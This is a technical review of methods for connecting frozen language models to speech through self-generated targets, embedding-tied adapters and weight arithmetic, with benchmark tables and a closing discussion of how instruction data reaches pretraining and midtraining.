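DiVA, short for Distilled Voice Assistant, doesn't generate answers for training at all. Held, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data*, compare speech and text at two points inside the system. The first loss works on the input to the language model:

$$L_{\text{input}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big\lVert e_n - z_{Q-N+n} \big\rVert_2$$

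Here *e* is the language model's vectors for the transcript's *N* tokens, and *z* is the adapter's *Q* output vectors, with *Q* larger than *N*. The loss pulls the last *N* adapter vectors towards the transcript's vectors. Each adapter vector can draw on those before it, so training the last *N* also trains the rest. The extra vectors leave room for other information about the voice.

The other loss works on the output. Just before the language model writes the first token of its reply, it has a final internal vector *h*, and it turns that vector into probabilities by multiplying it by a fixed matrix and applying a softmax. Held and colleagues minimise the distance between the vector it has after reading the transcript and the one it has after hearing the recording:

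$$L_{\text{output}} = \big\lVert h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{speech}} \big\rVert_2$$

If the two vectors are equal, the probabilities are equal too, since the matrix is frozen. The KL divergence is then zero, and there is no need to calculate it over a large vocabulary. In practice, Held and colleagues apply this loss only at the first token of the reply.

DiVA needs both losses. With the input loss alone, its text was often incoherent. With the output loss alone, it answered spoken questions well but replied directly to the speech even when a written instruction asked for a translation. It wrote in the requested language 1.4% of the time, compared with 74% with both losses. In this case, matching the reply without an instruction did not guarantee matching it with one, although DiVA's output loss covers a single token and a longer target might do better.

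Held and colleagues trained DiVA on 3,500 hours of volunteers reading English sentences, with a frozen Llama 3 as the language model. They asked 53 people to record things they would say to an assistant and to choose between two unlabelled replies. Participants preferred DiVA's reply in 374 of 522 comparisons (72%) with Qwen2-Audio, which had extensive instruction tuning on speech. Held and colleagues estimate that DiVA also used less than a hundredth of Qwen2-Audio's training compute.

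The preference rate measures the whole assistant, though, and the two assistants contain different language models. Some of DiVA's lead may come from people preferring Llama's answers to Qwen's, and the comparison can't separate that from how well each model is connected to speech. The benchmark results are less one-sided. DiVA was clearly better at spoken question answering, but it led in only two of seven languages in translation, Tamil and Turkish, and none of the models beat chance at detecting sarcasm.

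### Adding the speaker's voice to the text

Training on targets generated from transcripts mostly teaches the adapter to pass on words. To cover emotion, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *BLSP-Emo*, started with a BLSP model trained with the distribution-matching loss and used about 70,000 recordings with emotion labels. To generate targets, they asked the language model to continue each transcript in a way that reflects the labelled emotion. During training, the instruction mentions emotional tone without saying which emotion, so the model has to identify it from the recording.

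They also trained a version on the same recordings to output the emotion label itself. The comparison is useful because both versions start from the same model and have access to the same labels. The test used synthesised emotional speech, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 0 to 10.

| Model | Emotion identified (%) | Quality of reply | Empathy of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP, before emotion training | 36.8 | 8.6 | 7.1 |
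| Trained to output the label | 80.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| BLSP-Emo, trained on emotional continuations | 83.8 | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| Cascade with a separate emotion recogniser (WavLM) | 80.8 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

Training on labels taught the model to recognise emotion but left it unable to do anything else with speech. Continuations taught recognition slightly better without this loss. However, the cascade did as well as BLSP-Emo, so a system that has the emotion in words can respond to it without joint training.

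BLSP-Emo is also only a partial test of a frozen model, because in the emotion stage Wang and colleagues trained the speech encoder and added to the language model a small set of weights that act only on speech. They also used a second loss for predicting the human label directly. The results show that self-generated continuations are good targets, but not that an adapter alone could have learned as much from them.

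In *DeSTA2*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) kept the language model and the speech model frozen and covered much more than emotion. They wrote out each recording as a timestamped transcript followed by attributes such as gender, age, accent, pitch, volume, speaking speed and background noise. Some attributes came from human annotation and others from specialised recognition models. They gave this text to Llama3-8B-Instruct with one question, "What can you hear from the audio?", and used its answer as the training target.

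The dataset had 155 hours of audio, and the adapter had 22.3 million weights. DeSTA2 scored 56.8% on Dynamic-SUPERB, a set of 48 speech classification tasks, against 51.7% for Qwen2-Audio. A cascade that gave Llama3 the transcript and the output of the specialised models scored slightly higher, at 58.3%. DeSTA2 receives a transcript from Whisper along with the adapter's vectors, so the adapter doesn't have to convey the words on its own.

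Lu and colleagues tested other targets made from the same information. Training the model to output the transcript and attribute list gave 33.1%. An earlier recipe gave only 7.2%, even though the same Llama3-8B-Instruct wrote its targets. That recipe used a detailed system prompt to make Llama write captions, and the trained model tended to produce captions or transcripts whatever it was asked. The targets have to be what the right model would naturally write in response to the input it receives in training, not just any text it wrote.

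### From one prompt to 7,000

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeSTA2.5-Audio*, extended the method to environmental sounds and music and replaced the single question with 7,000 prompts, 4,000 for speech and 3,000 for the rest. Some prompts ask for a description, some ask the model to respond to the speaker's expression, and others pose an open question, such as where someone made the recording. Each clip was paired with several random prompts, which Llama3.1-8B-Instruct answered from a text description of the clip. This produced about 5 million examples from 7,000 hours of audio. Generating the answers took less than a day on one graphics processor. Training the adapter and its related parts, which have 131 million weights, took five days on eight graphics processors.

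The next table compares the result with Qwen2-Audio and with a cascade that gives Whisper's transcript to the same Llama model. SAKURA consists of multiple-choice questions about a speaker's gender, emotion or language, or about an animal sound. Its direct questions are about what is heard, such as which animal is making a sound. Its reasoning questions require a further step, such as deciding whether that animal is a mammal. Speech-IFEval measures whether answers follow format constraints, regardless of whether the model interpreted the audio correctly.

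| | Qwen2-Audio | DeSTA2.5-Audio | Whisper + Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of audio used to train the speech model | 510,000 | 7,000 | not applicable |
| SAKURA, direct questions (%) | 81.20 | 76.65 | 40.20 |
| SAKURA, reasoning questions (%) | 49.10 | 69.85 | 37.40 |
| Speech-IFEval (%) | 47.11 | 93.89 | 93.52 |
| VoiceBench, overall | 55.80 | 74.52 | 77.48 |

Qwen2-Audio does better than DeSTA2.5-Audio on direct questions about a sound, but it loses 32 points when the question needs a further step, while DeSTA2.5-Audio loses 7. A model that can usually name an animal from its call ought to know whether the animal is a mammal, so a failure to recognize sounds can't explain Qwen2-Audio's drop. Lu and colleagues attribute its good score on direct questions to its extensive instruction tuning, and they see the drop as a sign that it struggles to combine several steps.

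The two speech models are built on different language models, which weakens that explanation. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct may reason better than the Qwen model in Qwen2-Audio. When Lu and colleagues repeated their method with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a tenth of the data, they got 78.30% on direct questions and 68.65% on reasoning questions, so the small drop isn't unique to Llama. But Qwen2.5 is newer than Qwen2-Audio, and this result doesn't show how Qwen2-Audio's own language model would have done with self-generated answers.

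The comparison with the cascade is fairer because both systems use the same language model. DeSTA2.5-Audio follows format instructions as well as Llama does with a transcript, which is the method's aim. It also answers far more of the SAKURA questions correctly, as expected, because a transcript contains no animal sounds. On VoiceBench, where the words matter most, it scores 3 points below the cascade even though it also receives Whisper's transcript.

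Nobody wrote answers for DeSTA2.5-Audio, but its data still took a good deal of human work. Lu and colleagues put together the prompts, and annotators had labelled many of the clips in its 50 public source datasets. Those labels include emotion, gender and animal sounds. SAKURA's direct questions are new, but they cover properties that the training descriptions often state, so its reasoning questions are a better test of unseen tasks.

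### Training with no prompt

AzeroS, the model trained on the "walk in on us" recording, removes the prompts as well. It works without a transcript when someone uses it. Shao and colleagues gave it two speech encoders, each with its own adapter of 23.8 million weights, and trained the adapters in two stages.

In the first stage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers bare transcripts from about 22,000 hours of speech in several languages. These answers train only one adapter, which takes its input from an encoder built for speech recognition and translation. In the second stage, Qwen answers transcripts with labels for emotion, gender or age, from about 3,500 hours of speech. These answers train a second adapter, which takes its input from an encoder built to recognise speakers and their characteristics, while the first adapter stays fixed.

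| System | VoiceBench, overall | AIR-Bench, speech questions (%) | Gender (%) | Emotion (%) | Age (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper + Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.05 | 59.98 | 28.36 | 50.80 | 36.40 |
| AzeroS after the first stage | 73.63 | 56.98 | 30.47 | 46.40 | 34.60 |
| AzeroS after both stages | 73.13 | 77.25 | 86.75 | 71.45 | 61.30 |

After the first stage, AzeroS behaves much like a cascade. It does well when the words are enough and does no better than a cascade at recognising gender, emotion or age. The second stage adds 20 points on AIR-Bench and barely lowers the VoiceBench score. When the second stage used only labelled text, the VoiceBench score fell to 72.27, but it partly recovered when Shao and colleagues mixed in answers to bare transcripts. The score is 77.52 when the VoiceBench questions are typed, with special punctuation removed, which is about 4 points higher than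 AzeroS scores on the spoken versions.

Shao and colleagues credit most of this to the self-generated answers rather than the architecture. That seems right for VoiceBench, where a version with one training stage and a single Whisper encoder still scored 69.86. It is less convincing for AIR-Bench, where that version scored 68.99, more than 8 points below the full system. The voice encoder had already been trained on 8,000 hours of speech labelled for speaker, age, gender and emotion. AzeroS needs no spoken instructions, but it still depends on human labels, both in the encoder and in the text that Qwen answers.

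Zhou and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AzeroS, applied the same method to sound in general by having Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond to captions, and trained on only about 1,600 hours of audio. The version with a Whisper encoder scored 72.6% on the instruction-following part of MMAU-Pro, an audio benchmark, against 61.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni, the best of the other open models they list. Another version was slightly better at identifying sounds than Audio Flamingo 3, which had 46 times as many training examples.

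Their results for speech are much weaker. On the speech questions of MMAU, a related benchmark, the Whisper version scored 60.1%, well below the best open model's 73.7%. Increasing the main dataset from 400,000 to 4 million examples did not improve multiple-choice scores on MMAU, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that the encoder had become the limit. They then trained the adapter further on curated spoken questions and answers. On a smaller set of MMAU questions, the speech score rose from 60.4% to 65.5%, while the sound and music scores each fell by more than 4 points. Curated data can evidently improve speech performance beyond what generated answers to captions achieve, though here it weakened performance on sound and music.

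### Reasoning models and later training

Grinberg and Shahmohammadi (2026), in *ALARM*, call the method a common approach, but they found that it fails with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. When such a model works from a text description of audio, its reasoning refers to the description, so a system trained to reproduce that reasoning also refers to a description instead of the sound. The researchers therefore have the model rephrase its responses as if it had heard the audio. ALARM has 4 billion parameters and used 19,000 hours of audio, and it is the open model that scored 73.7% on MMAU's speech questions.

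Other developers have changed which version of the model writes the text. Most of the methods above train the adapter on answers that the language model wrote while reading. When the finished system answers from speech, it may make an early mistake that never occurred in those answers. *X-OPD* (2026) therefore lets the speech model write the answer and uses a text model to score each token *y_t*:

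$$A(y_t) = \log p_{\text{teacher}}\big(y_t \mid \text{text},\, y_{<t}\big) - \log p_{\text{student}}\big(y_t \mid \text{speech},\, y_{<t}\big)$$

The score is positive when the teacher, given the transcript, assigns the token a higher probability than the speech model did, and negative when it assigns a lower one. Training then makes tokens with positive scores more probable. The speech model still learns to behave as a text model would, even though the teacher no longer supplies an answer to copy.

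In the newest systems, this kind of supervision tends to be combined with other training data. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) describes a model that also replies in speech. Its training uses a weighted mix of two objectives, matching the distributions of a frozen teacher (the original text model) and minimizing the ordinary loss on the text in the data. Spark-Audio, an audio model from October 2026, writes answers from speech and from text, and a frozen text-only teacher scores them. According to the *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), this happens after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so the teacher supplements the supervised examples rather than replacing them.

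## The case that neither instruction data nor generated answers are needed

In the BLSP experiments, an adapter trained on recordings with ordinary transcripts learned to pass the words on to the language model, but it also learned to make the model transcribe them, whatever the instruction. Such recordings would be enough to extend a language model to speech if the adapter learned only to pass on the words. Shao and colleagues had the same problem with a version of AzeroS trained on plain transcription, which scored 22.26 on VoiceBench, compared with 57.89 when the language model had written the transcription-style replies itself.

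Several groups blame giving the adapter too much freedom rather than the transcripts, so their methods force the speech vectors to resemble the language model's input. Another group changes the language model's weights by simple addition.

### Tying speech vectors to words

Deng, Sun and Woodland (2024), in *Wav2Prompt*, explain the failure through attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines its input vectors into weighted averages. Very different sets of vectors can have the same average, so an adapter can learn to produce vectors that lead to the right transcript under the training instruction but look nothing like the vectors for the words. A new instruction changes the weights, and the output is no longer right. They instead train the adapter to match the language model's own embeddings of the transcript, which already work with any instruction.

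That requires one speech vector per token. Wav2Prompt gives each frame (a short slice of the recording) a weight between 0 and 1 and adds up the weights in order. Whenever the total reaches 1, it merges the frames added since the last merge into one vector and starts again. One loss pulls each merged vector towards the embedding of the matching token, and another adjusts the vectors so that the frozen model outputs the transcript.

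Wav2Prompt scored 13.8 BLEU translating from English to Spanish with Llama-2-7B and no translation data. A cascade with the same kind of encoder scored 14.0, and an ordinary adapter trained on transcripts scored 6.2. Without the loss that matches embeddings, Wav2Prompt fell to 5.4. The cascade was a weak baseline, though, since Llama scored 26.1 with perfect transcripts.

*SpeechMapper* (Mohapatra, Zanon Boito and Calapodescu, 2026) does most of its training with only the language model's embedding table, then connects the full frozen model for 1,000 steps of training on transcription. Keeping the embedding loss during those steps raised the share of Llama's translations that were in the requested language from 56.6% to 87%. With EuroLLM instead of Llama, SpeechMapper nearly matched a cascade on one set of questions about spoken passages (79.3% versus 79.8%) but trailed it by 14 points on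 another.

### DirectSpeech2LLM

*DirectSpeech2LLM* (Yadav, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to the cascade with a standard speech recognition loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC). CTC trains an encoder on recordings and transcripts that don't mark where each word occurs. The encoder gives every frame a probability for each token and for a "blank", which stands for no token. To turn a sequence of labels into a transcript, a program merges repeated labels and then deletes the blanks.

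Suppose the transcript is "good day" and the recording has three frames. Five sequences reduce to that transcript: good–good–day, good–day–day, blank–good–day, good–blank–day and good–day–blank. CTC adds up their probabilities:

$$P(Y \mid S) = \sum_{\pi \to Y}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(\pi_t \mid s_t)$$

Here *s_t* is the encoder's vector for frame *t*, and the sum runs over every label sequence π that reduces to the transcript *Y*. Training increases this sum without specifying which frame each label falls on.

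Normally a trainable layer converts *s_t* into token scores, so the vectors themselves can lie anywhere. Yadav and colleagues replace that layer with distances to the frozen language model's token embeddings *q_v*:

$$z_{t,v} = -\lVert s_t - q_v \rVert^2, \qquad p(v \mid s_t) = \frac{e^{z_{t,v}}}{\sum_u e^{z_{t,u}}}$$

If a frame's squared distance is 1 from "day" and 3 from "night", "day" is *e*² (about 7.4) times as likely as "night". To make "day" more likely, the encoder has to move the frame's vector closer to "day" relative to the other tokens. But squared distances of 101 and 103 would give the same ratio, so this loss alone doesn't make the vector close to any word. The commitment loss, a further term, pulls each non-blank frame towards its nearest token embedding.

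The system then averages each run of frames with the same label into one vector, which brings the sequence closer to the length of text. Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, calculate that English audiobooks contain about 3.3 text tokens per second, whereas Whisper's encoder produces 50 vectors per second. In their tests, a frozen language model transcribed best when it received about 4 to 12.5 vectors per second.

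The merged units don't have to match the language model's usual tokens exactly. DirectSpeech2LLM uses only 984 merged units, so the phrase "byte level tokenizer" takes nine units instead of the three tokens Qwen3 would use. When Yadav and colleagues restored the usual token boundaries, translation and emotion scores hardly changed.

Training used 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks. For the first 50,000 steps, Yadav and colleagues trained the encoder without running the language model. For the next 20,000, they added the usual loss for outputting the transcript, with the language model frozen. They then tested the system on translation and emotion recognition, neither of which was in the training data. In each cascade below, the language model receives the transcript from the encoder's own CTC output.

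| System | Words wrong when transcribing (%) | German (BLEU) | Chinese (BLEU) | Emotion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade with Qwen3-4B | 4.57 | 19.88 | 34.03 | 42.98 |
| DirectSpeech2LLM with Qwen3-4B | 4.28 | 19.97 | 33.74 | 40.16 |
| Cascade with Phi-3.1 | 5.12 | 19.37 | 17.52 | 44.76 |
| DirectSpeech2LLM with Phi-3.1 | 4.71 | 16.82 | 16.49 | 37.50 |

With Qwen, DirectSpeech2LLM translates about as well as the cascade. This is good evidence that transcripts can be enough when a task depends on the words, provided the language model is already instruction-tuned. The result is weaker with Phi, where German translation falls by 2.5 points and emotion recognition by 7.

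The emotion scores are little evidence that the model uses tone of voice, because the cascade gets 42.98% from the transcript alone and DirectSpeech2LLM scores slightly lower. Yadav and colleagues included the task mainly to check whether the model would follow a new instruction, and with Qwen it always did. They didn't test open-ended spoken questions like those in VoiceBench. DirectSpeech2LLM also transcribes long recordings poorly. On 20 minutes of speech, it got at least a third of the words wrong, while the encoder's CTC output alone got 12% wrong.

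### The blank vector

The German score of 19.97 depends on removing one vector. During training, the system averages all the blank frames into a single vector and puts it before the word vectors. If that vector is left in during translation, the score drops to 5.80 because the model tends to go back to transcribing. Moving the vector to the end raises the score to 19.80.

Yadav and colleagues' explanation is that every training example was a transcription task with the vector in the same position, so the model learned to associate a vector there with transcribing. Further experiments, all with Qwen3-4B, show how much this matters.

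| How the encoder scores tokens | Commitment loss | Blank vector in training | German, blank kept (BLEU) | German, no blank (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to embeddings | yes | yes | 5.80 | 19.97 |
| Distance to embeddings | no | yes | 5.59 | 19.69 |
| Distance to embeddings | yes | no | not applicable | 19.02 |
| Distance to embeddings | no | no | not applicable | 15.87 |
| Ordinary trainable layer | no | yes | 1.71 | 18.43 |
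| Ordinary trainable layer | no | no | not applicable | 1.30 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that closeness to the token embeddings matters less than earlier work assumed. That holds for the versions trained with a blank vector, where even the ordinary layer, which doesn't tie speech to the embeddings, reaches 18.43 once the blank is removed. But among the versions trained without one, dropping the commitment loss lowers the score by 3 points, and switching to the ordinary layer lowers it by nearly 15 more. Training on a single task seems to produce a signal for that task, which ends up somewhere in the input. A disposable blank vector can absorb most of it, but without one, the signal seems to get into the word vectors unless something constrains them.

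Removing the blank vector is an awkward fix because transcription still works better with it. Without it, the error rate on the harder audiobook test rises from 4.28% to 5.83%, and in one case the model translated a sentence into Portuguese when it should have repeated it. Adding German translation to the training data made the blank vector mostly harmless. On Chinese translation, which the model still had not been trained on, it then scored 34.20 with the vector and 35.23 without it. This remedy uses curated task data, although for only one task.

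### AlignFormer and the order of the prompt

*AlignFormer* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2024) also trains on transcripts alone and uses CTC to group frames. It passes each group through a Q-Former, which produces one vector per token, but it doesn't tie those vectors to the token embeddings. The language model is a frozen Phi-3.1, and the data are 38,000 hours of English speech.

Fan and colleagues found that AlignFormer followed 99% of the instructions for unseen tasks when the recording came before the instruction in training, but only 49% when the instruction came first. For a simpler adapter, the rates were 86% and 15%. The test prompts always put the instruction first, so familiarity with the test order can't explain why training with the recording first worked better. Fan and colleagues suggest that a fixed instruction at the start is easy to overfit to, whereas starting with a different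 recording each time has much the same effect as training on many different prompts.

Grouping the frames by token also helped. With a Q-Former that grouped every four frames regardless of the words, the language model received about as many vectors per second but followed only 25% of instructions when the recording came first.

However, "following" here mostly means answering in the right language or format. On an English listening exam with three choices per question, AlignFormer formatted its answer properly 99% of the time but was right only 32.45% of the time, which is about chance. When Fan and colleagues gave Phi the transcript from AlignFormer's own CTC layer, it answered 60.05% of the questions correctly. The transcript also raised German translation from 14.76 to 20.42 BLEU and emotion recognition from 31.18% to 45.04%. The encoder had recognised the words well enough, but much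 of their content did not reach the language model.

DirectSpeech2LLM loses less. With Phi, it beats AlignFormer on German, Chinese and emotion recognition after training on about a fortieth as much speech. The two systems differ in encoder as well as training method, so the method may not account for all of the advantage.

### Adding weights

None of these methods teaches the model much about tone of voice. In *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to add that knowledge by training the language model itself on speech. They then try to add instruction following without any speech instruction data. They call the result SpeechCombine.

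The idea comes from text models. *Chat Vector* (2023) subtracts the weights of the base model LLaMA-2 from those of its chat version and adds the difference to a copy of LLaMA-2 further pretrained on, for instance, Chinese text. The copy can then follow instructions in Chinese without Chinese instruction tuning. According to *GIFT* (2026), later researchers used such differences to transfer abilities from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to reasoning.

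SpeechCombine starts from the base model Qwen3-8B. Du and colleagues continue its pretraining on about 30,000 hours of speech, then combine three sets of weights:

$$\theta_{\text{combined}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + 0.85\,(\theta_{\text{speech}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + (\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

For example, a weight might be 0.50 in the base model, 0.70 after speech training and 0.40 in the instruct model. The speech change is +0.20 and the instruction change is −0.10, so the combined weight is 0.50 + 0.17 − 0.10 = 0.57. Every weight is combined in the same way, with no training afterward.

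It isn't obvious that this should work, because a network's output is not a simple sum of its weights. For small changes *a* and *b*, though, the output *f* is roughly linear:

$$f(\theta + a + b) \approx f(\theta) + \nabla f(\theta)\cdot a + \nabla f(\theta)\cdot b$$

Each change then has about the effect it would have alone. The approximation gets worse as the changes grow, which is a reason to keep only 85% of the speech change. Du and colleagues make a similar argument informally, saying that the instruction change was made for the base model and so should transfer best to a model still close to it.

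Each sentence in the speech data has a transcript and, for every word, numbers that record pitch (in three ways), duration and energy. About 60% of the sentences also have captions. One caption describes a high-pitched, angry excerpt that stresses the word "nose". GPT-OSS 120B wrote the captions from attributes such as pitch, speed, stressed words and emotion, several of which came from automatic tools.

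SpeechCombine can't recognise words on its own, so Whisper transcribes the recording first and the model receives the transcript along with the numbers. Spoken general-knowledge questions therefore mainly test whether the new weights have damaged the language model. On one set of science questions, SpeechCombine scored 86.59%, against 83.29% for the Qwen3-8B instruct model with the transcript alone. On a test of truthfulness, SpeechCombine scored 60.09%, against 71.12% for the instruct model.

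### Emphasis and emotion

Tasks that depend on the speaker's voice are a harder test. In the emphasis task, the model lists the words the speaker stressed, and F1 measures how well its list matches the correct one.

| System | Emphasis (F1) | Emotion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechCombine | 60.84 | 52.70 |
| Qwen3-8B with the same speech training and about 10,000 hours of speech instruction data | 2.61 | 48.90 |
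| Cascade: Whisper + Qwen3-8B instruct model | 19.91 | 55.42 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 28.76 | 74.74 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 42.99 | 48.53 |

The gap between 60.84 and 2.61 exaggerates SpeechCombine's advantage over instruction tuning. The cascade scores 19.91 by guessing from the transcript without access to the voice, so the instruction-tuned model's much lower score must have a cause other than an inability to detect emphasis. The lead over GPT-4o-Audio and Fun-Audio-Chat is more impressive, although SpeechCombine had some help with its prompt.

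Emphasis is also less of an unseen task than it appears, because the captions for more than 15,000 hours of the speech data include information about which words the speaker stressed. SpeechCombine never trained on a question about emphasis, but it trained on many captions that contain the answer. Only about 100 hours had captions that mention emotion, and Du and colleagues think this shortage explains why SpeechCombine scores below the cascade on the emotion task. If they are right, adding weights lets a model answer questions about what its speech training covered but doesn't remove the need for labelled speech.

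Their ablations support this reading. The emphasis score falls to 0.39 without captions and to 0.40 without transcripts in the speech training. The second result suggests that the model needs the text to connect its language skills to the numbers.

Du and colleagues also tested a version that replaced the instruction change with worked examples in the prompt. It scored 40.38, higher than Fun-Audio-Chat. The full model scored 53.14 when it answered without reasoning first, and reasoning added nearly 8 points. So the speech training accounts for much of the result, and the instruction change, which comes from a text model's instruction tuning, improves on it.

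In a separate set of runs, raising the weight on the speech change from 0.80 to 0.85 improved emphasis detection from 55.79 to 60.84 but lowered emotion recognition from 62.04% to 50.75%. At 0.80, SpeechCombine would have beaten the cascade on emotion but still trailed Fun-Audio-Chat by a wide margin. Olmo (32.32) and Llama (33.02) models did much worse than Qwen on emphasis.

### Getting the model to use tone

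SpeechCombine doesn't reliably use the information it has about the voice. When it was asked which word a speaker stressed, it tended to work out which word ought to be stressed from the sentence's meaning. To prevent this, Du and colleagues began its reasoning with the words "Based on the prosody". It then examined the pitch and energy of each word, and in their example it found the right one. They acknowledge that this gives SpeechCombine a mild advantage over the models it was compared with. For emotion, they prompted it to reply empathetically.

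The model's output format is unstable, so they also restrict which tokens it can produce at certain points. Without these restrictions, and with reasoning turned off, the emphasis score falls from 53.14 to 27.73. Producing expressive speech was easier than interpreting it. SpeechCombine could stress a requested word without special wording, and its F1 score of 31.42 on that task was higher than that of the other models of similar size.

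A second speech model gives some support for adding weights. In *TASTE2*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also train a base model on speech, then add half of the weight change from instruction tuning, keeping only the 30% of weights that changed most. This version answered 56.3% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 53.0% when speech training started from the instruct model and 57.3% for the instruct model working in text. Both speech versions were also trained on nearly 1,500 hours of dialogue, so the result doesn't support doing without task data.

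## How much instruction data is already inside the model

A speech model trained without spoken instruction data can still contain a language model trained on millions of written instructions. When Shao and colleagues say that AzeroS needs no instruction-tuning data, they mean data for the speech training. Hewitt and colleagues train on answers alone, which leaves instructions out of the tuning data. Neither paper's claim covers the data used in earlier training. It would be much harder to test whether a model can handle new tasks without instruction data at any stage, including pretraining, partly because few developers publish their pretraining data.

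### How instruction text gets into pretraining

Some instruction data gets into pretraining by accident, because the web is full of forum threads, help pages and exam papers with answers. Most of LIMA's tuning pairs came from pages like these, so a broad web crawl used to train a base model probably contains many similar pages, and perhaps some of the same ones.

Filtering web pages can add to this even if no one includes an instruction dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a classifier that scores web pages for quality. Following an earlier web dataset called DCLM, the developers trained the classifier to prefer text like OpenHermes-2.5, an instruction dataset, and ELI5, a collection of questions and explanations. They also used chat data as examples of preferred text, including logs of real conversations with ChatGPT. The final training mix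 repeats the highest-scoring pages up to seven times, which favours pages that read like good answers.

Developers also add instruction data on purpose, mostly in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix. Olmo 3's midtraining mix has 100 billion tokens:

| Kind of text in Olmo 3's midtraining mix | Share of tokens (%) |
|---|---|
| Flan instruction data | 5.0 |
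| Tülu 3 instruction-tuning data | 1.1 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3 |
| Synthetic maths | 19.2 |
| Code | 20.0 |
| Web pages and scientific papers | 32.4 |

The first two rows total about 16 million documents, compared with LIMA's 1,000 pairs. The Tülu 3 data is the same kind that helped make Tülu 3 405B an instruct model, but here the developers added it to a base model to prepare it for instruction tuning. They separated messages with blank lines because the base model began to produce the special tokens that mark chat turns when those were included in the data. The model's GSM8K score then fell from 49.43% to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers.

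In a test on an earlier version of the mix, including the instruction data and reasoning traces raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7, with the largest gain in maths (43.1 to 48.7). The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the instruction data, because the developers removed both kinds of data together. They also hadn't yet removed benchmark questions from the mix, and Flan contained many of them.

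Midtraining data for models other than Olmo 3 also includes instruction data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of Flan data in the pool for OLMo 2's midtraining. *MidTool* (2026) describes a midtraining mix of 20.3 billion tokens that includes questions and answers as well as records of agents using software tools.

This changes how to read some of the evidence that pretraining supplies the ability. For example, Vergara-Browne and colleagues raised Olmo3-32B's score on GSM8K with a 545-byte program. More than half of the synthetic maths in Olmo 3's midtraining mix came from a dataset that the developers had built for OLMo 2 and judged by its effect on GSM8K. In a small trial, 5 billion tokens of that dataset, mixed with web text, raised a model's GSM8K score by 38.2 points. If Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the released base model, which comes after midtraining, their program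 drew on an ability that the model's developers had deliberately trained.

### Older and newer base models

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) estimates how much this kind of preparation matters. Training on the test task means using knowledge of a test's task during training, which is different from leaking the test's actual questions. The paper compares 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, divided into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP Neo included instruction data in pretraining, and StableLM 2 rewrote some of its pretraining data to look more like question answering.

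They modelled a benchmark score *A* as

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here *C* is the compute used in pretraining, *r* is the score from guessing, and *c_e* is the point on the log-compute scale where models start to beat guessing. The slope α is the gain from further compute, and ε is random noise. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. θ is therefore the average advantage of newer models at equal compute, which came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

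Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the difference between the groups became small and statistically insignificant. Training date is only a rough stand-in for instruction data, since other things also changed in late 2023. But tuning only the older models on task data produced a gap much like the original, so differences in task data are a likely explanation.

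Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU came from familiarity with the multiple-choice format, so their higher scores don't necessarily mean they had learned more facts. The newer models had no clear lead on ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that normally check which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. Listing the same answers as lettered options produced a gap about as large as MMLU's, and removing the lettered options from MMLU eliminated its gap.

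After tuning on 64,000 multiple-choice examples, models began to beat guessing on MMLU at roughly a seventeenth of the pretraining compute they otherwise needed, about the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model instead of the 6.9-billion-parameter one. This supports the idea that a base model can have knowledge it can't yet show, but it weakens the claim that very little data is needed to bring that knowledge out. The researchers say that putting models on an equal footing generally takes substantial tuning. So when a newer base model does well after a thousand examples, its performance may come partly from a much larger number of examples in its pretraining data.

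### The check with OLMo

Hewitt and colleagues anticipated this problem. They say their results would be less surprising if the base models had already been trained on instruction data, and they had no assurance that Llama-2 had not been. They therefore also ran the main experiments on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose developers had said publicly that they did not intentionally include such data. The version matters because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list OLMo 1.7 among the models whose training data does include instruction data.

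Response tuning worked about equally well on both models, with win rates around 43%. This is good evidence that response tuning doesn't depend on instruction data developers added on purpose.

The check with OLMo can't rule out a role for instruction text that got into the pretraining data by accident. OLMo may well have learned from web pages how questions and answers go together, and LIMA's answers resemble such pages. This doesn't count against Hewitt and colleagues if their claim is that ordinary pretraining text teaches the link between requests and answers, because forum threads are then part of the explanation. But the check doesn't support the stronger claim that a model needs no examples of the link at all.

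The similar win rates also don't show that the two models are equally good at following instructions. Each response-tuned model was compared with an instruction-tuned copy of the same base model. If OLMo was worse at following instructions because it was trained on fewer of them, its instruction-tuned copy probably was too, and the win rate might hardly change.

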